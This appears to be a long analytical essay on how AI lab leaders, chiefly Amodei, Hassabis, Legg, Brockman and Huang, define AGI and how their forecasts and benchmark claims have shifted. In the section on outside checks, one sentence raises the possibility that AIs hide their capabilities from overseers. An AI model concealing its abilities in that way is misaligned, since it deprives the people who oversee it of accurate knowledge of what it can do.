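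Amodei used a different description three months after the essay. On 21 January 2025, he told the Wall Street Journal at Davos that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost everything", and eventually better than all humans at everything, "even robotics". He didn't know whether this would happen in 2027 and thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* carried the remarks from Ars Technica, and Windows Central summarised the forecast as two to three years.

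"Better than almost all humans" is a fairly low bar in skilled work such as programming, which most people have never learned. A model that matched an ordinary professional in every field would therefore meet the Davos description but still fall far short of a Nobel laureate. However, the "almost everything" in the Davos description is broader than the essay's "most relevant fields". The 2027 date is therefore not an update to the essay's 2026, because the two forecasts are about different systems.

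By July 2025, Amodei had become blunter in his criticism of the term "AGI". When Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast asked why his timeline was so short, he replied that it depended on what Kantrowitz meant by "timeline". In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls "AGI" and "superintelligence" "totally meaningless", compares AGI to a marketing term, and says it sounds designed to "activate people's dopamine". Altman also called AGI a marketing term about thirteen months later.

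Amodei instead offered Kantrowitz a curve. He pointed out that if something doubles every six months, then two years before it arrives it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there, so people underestimate how close it is. He put the chance that models would stop improving within the next two years at 20 or 25%. Unlike most timeline statements, this forecast has a number and a deadline, but it is about whether progress continues and doesn't predict when a particular level of AI will arrive. Altman's preference for a rising curve has the same drawback.

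In the same interview, Amodei explained why an AI that can't keep learning after its release would still matter. He asked Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel laureate who couldn't absorb a new textbook, and said ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. About a week later, Altman said he didn't call GPT-5 AGI because it couldn't keep learning after release. In 2026, Amodei said existing methods might be enough to reach the country of geniuses without this ability, though he wasn't sure. So a system could quite possibly qualify as powerful AI but fail Altman's test for AGI, even though powerful AI requires much greater ability.

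### One essay, several bars

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published his second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, this one about the risks (Fortune, 2026). He repeated the list of properties almost word for word and wrote that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few.

He presented the interval of one to two years as a repeat of the first essay, but that essay gave a year, 2026. Counted from January 2026, one to two years means 2027 or early 2028, so his earliest date was now up to a year later, though his phrasing made it sound unchanged. Because he repeated the definition in full, this is one of the few cases where a lab leader changed his date while demonstrably keeping the same threshold. The change is small, and he was open about his uncertainty both times.

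Elsewhere in the essay he was less careful. He wrote that, if the trend continued, AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years at most. In a footnote, he put AI "more capable than everyone" one to two years away. He also asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser facing a new country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". None of these descriptions quite matches the list in his definition. Statesmanship, for instance, depends on persuasion and political judgement, and he names neither among the fields there.

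Journalists then loosened it further. Fortune kept the caution, reporting that powerful AI "may materialize" as soon as the next one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive in one or two years, which is much firmer than a decent chance.

The following month Amodei gave Patel his most explicit probabilities. He was 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years, and he thought it was crazy to say that it would not happen by 2035. He attributed roughly half of the remaining doubt to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

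About half an hour later, he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%" while discussing whether an AI could replace a video editor with six months' experience of the job. He expected the country of geniuses to be able to do this. Since the two events are nearly the same, he probably meant "almost certain" by the figures and hadn't calculated them.

He also remembered his old forecast as firmer than it was. He told Patel he had written that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", with a year or two of error either way. In the essay, he gave 2026 only as the earliest date and allowed that it could take much longer. Patel had just read him Anthropic's prediction that AI would have abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei accepted this as his description, although matching a laureate is easier than being smarter than one, as the essay required.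 How accurate the forecast turns out to be depends partly on which version one judges.

### What an outsider could check

Anyone with access to a released model can check in an afternoon whether it accepts video or operates a mouse, but it is much harder to establish whether it does so better than the most capable humans. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks for models, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. But even a score of 100% would only show that a model can complete those tasks.

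The speed requirement in Amodei's definition is easy to measure, but it didn't distinguish powerful AI from the models people were already using in 2024. He noted in the first essay that those models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty, 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The number of copies depends mostly on hardware, and usually only the lab knows it. An outsider would need to know how many chips trained the model and how many each copy uses. Oddly, an advance in training could also disqualify a model. If a lab learned to train an equally able model on a tenth of the chips, those chips would run only a tenth as many copies, so the model might no longer meet the requirement.

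Independent testers can measure autonomy, at least in part. Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. But his definition gives no reliability level, and it is unclear whether "weeks" refers to the model's running time or the time a human would need. A model that runs for one week at ten times human speed does ten weeks of human work, and at a hundred times human speed it does nearly two years' worth. "Weeks" could therefore mean about 80 hours of an employee's time or many times that.

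Three of the five fields Amodei names in his standard for ability (mathematics, programming and engineering) have no Nobel Prize of their own. He presumably means the best people in each field, which is clear enough for conversation. But nobody can check that a novel is extremely good the way mathematicians can check a proof of an unsolved theorem, and readers will disagree about it for years. Amodei has also said he is least certain that AI will succeed at this kind of task, so the last part of his definition to come true may be the hardest to confirm.

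Amodei has a simpler test for whether the country of geniuses exists. He told Patel that if it did, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. That may be true if the geniuses' work is public, but *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a lab might build them and keep them secret, or the AIs might be capable and hostile enough to hide what they can do. A lab's secrecy is the more ordinary worry, and it applies equally to Altman's forecast of an internal system that he would call AGI.

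Even so, the list has a practical advantage over a single term, because people can disagree with it item by item. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a notice on the website of an AGI journal, condenses the list to five properties and treats them as a checklist. According to the notice, AI already has the speed in some domains, though not in real-time learning, and its use of digital tools is well under way, but top-level ability, long autonomy and the coordination of many copies remain significant obstacles. The notice also criticises Amodei for leaving out robust generalisation, abstraction and world models (internal representations of how things behave).

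Whether that omission matters depends on the definition's purpose. Amodei wants to know when AI will start curing diseases or threatening governments, so how the system gets its results makes little difference to him. A researcher who doubts that current methods will ever produce such a system will care about generalisation, because a model that lacks it may do very well on familiar problems but fail on new ones.

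### "I never use those terms"

Amodei told Kantrowitz in July 2025 that he never uses "AGI" or "superintelligence" in public and is careful to criticise them. This is a fair description of his habits. In the 2023 interview he answered Patel's questions about human-level AI without using "AGI", and in the 2024 essay he mentioned the term to complain about it. But he can't always choose the wording of an event. In January 2026 he appeared with Hassabis at Davos in a session called "The Day After AGI", which the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast.

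"Never" is too strong, at least for what he said afterwards. In February 2026 he told Patel that not even "AGI or powerful AI or 'country of geniuses in a data center'" would be an infinitely compelling product, as if the three were interchangeable. When Patel described people who think that "we're basically at AGI" and that only slow adoption hides it, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." Patel had introduced the word, and refusing it would have been pedantic. But denying that AGI has arrived requires some idea of what it would be, and by then Amodei evidently had one, probably his own list.

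### Outdated, or renamed?

A month earlier his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had told CNBC that by some definitions AI had already surpassed AGI. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports her view that the concept was once useful for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, but is "now wrong or maybe not wrong, but just outdated". She gave the example of Claude, which could write code about as well as many of Anthropic's engineers but still could not do many things that people can.

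The siblings' statements are compatible, because she said "by some definitions" and he was presumably using a stricter one. He dislikes the term mainly for its vagueness and hype, while she thinks the comparison with a human breaks down when a system is far ahead in one skill and far behind in another. Her point is close to what he told Patel in 2023 about the letter E and the failed proofs. By January 2026 he seemed less troubled by such unevenness, writing in a footnote to the second essay that AI was advancing "fairly uniformly" and that an uneven profile might not matter in the end.

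Powerful AI can reasonably be called a kind of AGI, but a much more demanding kind than most. Some people think Amodei has only changed the label. Business Insider presented his list in October 2024 as, in effect, his definition of AGI, and he has since used the two terms side by side. But an AI that could do the job of a median office worker would be AGI by Altman's 2023 description, and it would not be capable enough to meet Amodei's list. A single machine smarter than every human would meet OpenAI's description, "generally smarter than humans", yet it would not be powerful AI if the lab could afford to run only a hundred copies. The modest name can therefore mislead too, since a minister who hears that "powerful AI" is two years off may picture a better chatbot.

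Amodei has also sometimes moved back towards the old meaning. Glenn Lockwood, who collects AI forecasts on his website, quotes him as saying in 2026 that he expects powerful AI in "much less than 5 years" and that it would be able to do "most or all jobs". This is very close to the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter.

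## Has Demis Hassabis kept to one definition?

Demis Hassabis has kept his main definition of AGI but changed what he lists under it. Since at least January 2025 he has described AGI, in almost the same words each time, as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In January 2026 he added physical skill, which few people would call cognitive. He moved his forecast for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026, back to about the same years he gave in January 2025.

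These are his main dated forecasts, with each one converted into calendar years.

| Date | Occasion | What he stressed | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | Human-level intelligence | Could be "just a few years" | Unclear |
| February 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | "AGI-like" systems | Would not be surprised within a decade | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Consistency, planning, memory, new conjectures | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
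| June 2025 | WIRED | Consistency, invention | Maybe 50% in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Consistency, invention | 50% by 2030 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Axios | Consistency, continual learning, invention | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Big Technology Podcast, Davos | The highest creativity, physical intelligence | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
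| April 2026 | Interview | Shortage of computing power | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | Scale and speed of the change | Three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Full range of cognition | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

### The only known example

Hassabis explained his choice of definition in WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025). He said the human mind is the only proof we have, "maybe in the universe", that general intelligence is possible, so anyone who claims to have built a general intelligence should show that it generalises to everything the mind can do.

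This is a good reason to think AGI is possible, but a weaker reason to require every human ability. Birds were once the best proof that something heavier than air could fly under its own power, but an aeroplane doesn't have to do everything a bird can. The human mind is a steadier standard than the paid work in OpenAI's Charter, though, because it hardly changes from one decade to the next.

### What "all" has come to cover

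In February 2026 Hassabis said that his definition "has never changed". He had already told Alex Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) that DeepMind had "a consistent view" of AGI, and he made the same point to WIRED. His wording since then supports him, but the earlier record is less clear. In July 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, he preferred broad ability across many tasks to the Turing test as a benchmark. "Many tasks" is a lower bar than "all cognitive capabilities", though he was comparing two kinds of test and may have had the higher bar in mind.

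The specific requirements he attaches to his main definition have changed more than the definition itself. In January 2025 he included consistency, saying that an AGI should be robust across all cognitive tasks. By June, the lack of consistency was one of his main reasons for saying that AGI had not arrived. He said AI could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard but still make mistakes in school maths or miscount the letters in a word. By December he was calling such systems "jagged intelligences", according to a summary of his Axios interview.

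Hassabis also mentioned planning in January 2025, by which he meant making plans made up of smaller plans. A year later he gave the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

Continual learning, which Altman said GPT-5 lacked, seems to have grown out of what Hassabis first called long-term memory. By January 2026 he was describing learning as "almost a defining feature" of AGI and saying that "general" means able to learn in any domain. This differs slightly from his headline definition, because being able to learn is separate from what someone or something can already do. A bright child can learn almost anything despite having few skills yet, and a finished model might match everything people can do today without being able to learn anything new.

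Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that he had "always" used invention as a benchmark, meaning that an AI should come up with new scientific conjectures as well as prove existing ones. His example was whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. A year later he asked for "the highest levels of human creativity", including in art. The system should be able to found a new genre, as Picasso did, and not just produce a pastiche.

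Most of these changes don't alter the definition. "All" already covers anything a human mind can do, so Hassabis can mention planning one year and painting the next without making the definition stricter. His list mainly describes what current models lack, so it should change as they improve.

Physical intelligence is an exception. In January 2026 he said he would "add in" this requirement, and he mentioned the elite sportspeople walking around Davos. Seven months earlier he had told WIRED that it might take another decade or more for AGI, "this sort of digital intelligence", to have much effect on the physical world, including factories and robots. His definition at that time evidently did not require physical intelligence.

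So he raised the threshold, at least for that interview, but still forecast AGI in five to ten years. He may have expected robots to catch up quickly. Or he may have based the forecast on cognitive abilities alone and added physical ones to his definition without updating the forecast.

### "Absolutely not"

Hassabis gave this demanding version in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026). Kantrowitz had told him that his rival Sam Altman wanted everyone to agree that AGI had "whooshed by" and to move on to superintelligence. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied. He said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that it had always had a scientific definition. Later he asked why companies that think AGI is around the corner would bother with advertising.

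The remark about advertising is a weak argument, because a company might need the money to get to AGI. The claim about science is also too strong, because a scientific definition would normally come with a way to tell whether something meets it. Two months later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at his own company that included his co-founder Shane Legg, said there was "no clear framework for measuring progress" towards AGI. Hassabis does have a definition that he has repeated for some time, which is more than Altman has.

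Some reporting made his standard for AGI sound even higher. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes the "all" definition accurately, but then describes an AI whose abilities and pace humans could hardly match, if at all. Hassabis had said nearly the opposite, that he wanted AI to do what the best humans have already done.

### Einstein in 1911

Hassabis's best-known test for AGI is whether a model can invent something new. Someone trains a model only on what people knew up to 1911, then sees whether it can find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

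By 1911, physicists had much of what they needed for general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The model would have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. Its answer would be easy to check, because the right equations account for Mercury's orbit.

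The test has no settled form. In January 2025 Hassabis asked only whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he suggested a cutoff of 1900. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives the 1911 version. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a model that knows science up to 1901 and must derive Einstein's papers of 1905. An earlier cutoff makes general relativity harder to reach, because a model that starts from 1900 must also come up with special relativity, which a model that starts from 1911 can read about.

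The test would also be hard to run fairly. A single modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and there is far less text from before 1911 than developers normally use to train a large model. Asking the model for a theory in which gravity bends space would also reveal the main idea. The testers would have to decide how many attempts the model gets, since one success in a million tries is less impressive than one in ten, especially if a person who already knows the theory picks out the success.

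The test demands more than most humans can do, so if general intelligence required passing it, nearly everyone who has ever lived would lack general intelligence. Every physicist of 1911 had access to the same facts, and almost none of them found the theory. David Hilbert reached the equations at about the same time as Einstein, but only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem.

Kantrowitz raised a version of this objection in January 2026, suggesting that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would count as superintelligent. "Of course not," Hassabis replied, arguing that individual humans have come up with new theories. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that can do things no human brain can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

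Hassabis's existence proof covers each ability separately, but he wants one system that could do all of these things. Einstein shows that a human brain can produce general relativity, and Mozart shows that one can transform music, but nobody has done both and also played sport at an elite level. Hassabis could reply that all healthy brains have roughly the same design, and that he is asking what that design can achieve. But then a family of AI models with one design and different training should also qualify, and it is not clear that he would accept that.

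Passing the 1911 test would not be enough for AGI either, because a model could rediscover general relativity and still be unable to plan a house move. The test checks only one item on Hassabis's list, although that item is probably the hardest to fake.

Recent results have come closer to that item than Hassabis expected. In January 2026 he said that AI was "nowhere near" this level of creativity, however many Erdős problems (puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) it solved. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days that November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. The proof does not meet his standard, because Riemann posed the question 167 years earlier. The framework comes closer because it is a new physical theory, but people still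 set the agenda and suggested the initial strategies, and a candidate theory may turn out to be wrong.

### Minimal and full AGI

Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, uses two thresholds. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, he chose this level to avoid setting the standard too high or too low. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including the rare achievements Hassabis likes to mention.

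In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. More than ten years earlier, he had published a forecast of human-level AI on his blog, centred on the same year.

The podcast came out in December 2025, the same month Hassabis told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away. Legg's forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2028 doesn't necessarily contradict that estimate, because Hassabis was forecasting something much closer to what Legg calls full AGI.

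Legg has since put his name to the harder definition too. In September 2026 he, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that AI still failed at some basic tasks but they expected "those gaps to be closed soon". Legg also told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. He could have meant either threshold, since a system that fails at basic tasks may well fall short of the lower one too.

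### Later, then sooner

Hassabis's forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI could be just a few years off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025 he said three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. A year later he said five to ten, or 2031 to 2036. The last two ranges don't overlap, so taken literally, he pushed AGI back by several years while the models improved a great deal.

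The new physical requirement can't explain all of this, because he was already saying five to ten years in June 2025, before he mentioned it. He may have become more cautious, or he may just use ranges loosely. In his session with Dario Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, which is within five years. He told Kantrowitz at the same forum that AGI was "five to ten years away", which suggests that it probably won't arrive that soon.

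He then shortened his forecast several times. 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up. Around the middle of the year he told Semafor two to five years, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it would take two to three years and that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

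The Paper (澎湃新闻) called the October forecast his most urgent yet. Its wait of two to three years is the shortest on the list, but counted from October 2026 it ends between late 2028 and late 2029, within the range he gave in January 2025. Judging by those two interviews alone, he had barely changed his mind.

Since January 2026, though, he has moved the start of his predicted range for AGI more than two years earlier and the end about six years earlier. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation and may be sufficient. But neither Kanchwala nor 澎湃新闻 mentions sport or robots in describing what he now means by AGI. If he has dropped physical intelligence, part of the change comes from a less demanding definition.

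### Can anyone tick off "all"?

When WIRED's Steven Levy asked whether AGI arrives once "all the check marks are filled in", Hassabis said yes. But nobody has a complete list of human cognitive abilities, so sceptics can always add another ability and labs can always say it doesn't matter.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism. Its author thinks Hassabis seems unsure what is still missing, and finds this hard to reconcile with a forecast of three to five years. Researchers have worked for decades on several of the problems he names. A problem's age has become a less reliable guide to how long it will stay unsolved, as the Riemann hypothesis shows, but it is still odd to predict when researchers will finish solving a list of problems that nobody has written down.

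The post's author suggests forecasting each ability separately and guesses that this would make most people's dates later. Arithmetic supports that guess. If five missing abilities each have an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One breakthrough might well produce several of them together, so the real figure is probably between 33% and 80%. The chance of having all five can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one.

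Hassabis proposed a more practical check in July 2025, when he told Fridman that one could test a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. This check could be finished, unlike testing an endless list of tasks. Passing it would not prove that the system could do everything, and somebody would still have to decide which flaws are obvious.

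A definition that nobody can check exactly can also be useful for comparing one person's forecasts. If Hassabis means the same thing by "all" each time, a shorter timeline shows that he has become more optimistic about AI, even if nobody can name the day AGI arrives. This is a fairly good defense of his headline definition, but not of the physical requirement. An interviewer could clear up much of the doubt by asking whether the system he expects in 2028 or 2029 will have to be able to play tennis.

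## Who has said AGI is already here, and by what definition?

People have announced the arrival of AGI since at least 2023, but most of them either used a definition that was easy to meet or gave none. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the most careful case, and one of the earliest, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued in October 2023 that the chatbots of the time would one day count as the first true AGIs.

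### General, but not very good

Earlier AI programs did one job or a fixed set of jobs. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models were general in five ways: the models covered almost any topic, performed many kinds of task, worked with images and sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could learn a new task from a description or a few examples. They considered the last ability the most important because it let a model attempt tasks its designers had never thought of.

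In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that language models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but said that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which was a different project. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for different jobs.

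Their argument depends on separating generality, or breadth, from level of ability. Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He said that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence. He thinks learning to predict the next word, as models do, differs from learning chess because predicting well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

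Generality can't be completely separated from ability, though. A coin can answer any yes-or-no question, but nobody would call it general, because the tasks a system attempts count only if it does them tolerably well. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accordingly wrote that models "perform competently" at almost any information task with a measurable result. Their scheme therefore requires a minimum level of ability, and a critic can accept the whole scheme but deny that the models of 2023 reached that level. The two writers conceded that a model that passes a law exam is still not qualified to be a lawyer.

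Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied to the essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He noted that Altman had also announced that September, perhaps as a joke, that "AGI has been achieved internally", then took it back a few hours later. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called the essay a maze of "hype and moving goalposts" in a podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023). Altman had made the opposite complaint that month, that people raise the bar whenever AI improves.

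Even so, the essay's position has some academic support. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have since argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, according to Johnson, who wrote about their article for the university.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026, eight days after Altman told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI. At a press briefing that day, a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack's account, quoted by Siegler, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

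On whether AGI had arrived, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," but added, "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Gizmodo reported that he expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) also reports his personal belief, along with the phrase he used to end the briefing. He did not formally declare on the company's behalf that AGI had arrived.

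Since Brockman gave no definition, journalists supplied three different ones. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the Charter's wording about most economically valuable work. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) said that OpenAI had once required a system to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is much stricter than the Charter's "most". Readers of the three articles could reasonably have thought Brockman had made three different claims.

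Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he discussed computer use, in which a model works with a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Forlini reports that he saw this as a possible start of the AGI era. In April he had told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and would still be jagged, but would handle "almost" any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The remark appears in StationLM's summary of the episode, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

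That April threshold is specific enough to check roughly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra improved more in speed than in score, and 72.6% is well short of "almost any" task. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office work. Brockman could reply that benchmark designers choose hard tasks on purpose, so a model might fail a quarter of them and still manage nearly everything in an ordinary office.

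He also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment, as he had once predicted. Huxiu reports that Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, similarly expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point, even afterwards. If Karpathy is right, Brockman's prediction that people will look back and date AGI to about now will probably prove wrong, however capable Astra is.

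### The interview recorded earlier

Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* on 4 September, but Brockman had recorded it before the release. He in effect called AGI "this almost blurry thing", since everyone has their own definition, and said we were "in some ways" in the AGI era now. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He became firmer after the recording, although the order of publication makes it look as if he became more cautious overnight.

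Brockman referred to "most people's AGI threshold," which a survey could test, but he didn't cite a survey or say what he thought that threshold was.

The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that where a system stores its memories, in the model itself or in a file of notes, is a detail as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. This condition looks easier to meet than the continual learning that Altman found missing in GPT-5, because a model that takes good notes might satisfy Brockman without any change in how models learn. Altman might accept notes too, but he has not said so.

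The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, wrongly links one of Brockman's best-known remarks from that week, "For me personally, I do think we're there", to the Stratechery interview. The transcript doesn't contain it. StudioMeyer, a company blog, places the remark in the press briefing, which fits The Next Web's account.

### Huang's two declarations

On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that it had taken only four years to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o1 model and then to GPT-6 Astra, and that AGI had arrived. Huxiu quotes the post, which does not define AGI. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

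It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first, in March, came with a definition supplied by his interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked how far away we were from an AI that could "essentially do your job", which he spelled out as starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.

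Huang then explained his reading of the question: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent making a simple app that a few billion people each pay 50 cents to use, after which the business folds. Three billion users would bring in $1.5 billion in revenue, but Fridman had asked about a company's value and about running it successfully. Huang said only that his example was "not out of the question", and he did not name a company that an AI had built.

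Moments later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". He had accepted the billion-dollar part of Fridman's definition but, in effect, rejected the part about doing his job, which is to build and run Nvidia. Altman thought even the billion-dollar part was probably years away.

Huang had used a definition of AGI that was easier to meet at the 2023 DealBook Summit. He described it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). Astra's exam results would arguably have met that standard, so it would have supported his September post better than Fridman's definition does.

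### One model, two scores

The most striking evidence for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says people can solve all the games. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model each stage of a game and passes back its moves.

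ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

Both scores are legitimate because they measure different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter shows what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own memory features. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

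Much of the coverage, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. This exaggerated the improvement, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories roughly tripled the company's scores. If ARC Prize's test had shown the same gain, Sol would have scored about 23%. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

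ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and they cover a tiny share of the skills people can acquire. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated after Astra's result that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell 37 points short.

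By November, models from three labs had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, and at 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. The 100% evidently came from using an adapter, since the same list has the September model at 99.95%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Another Gemini 4 model had scored 97.46% in October, the same month Hassabis, whose company makes Gemini, said AGI was still two to three years away.

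### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an assessment of what Brockman and Huang had said. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society thinks no generally accepted test exists, so it compared the public evidence about Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

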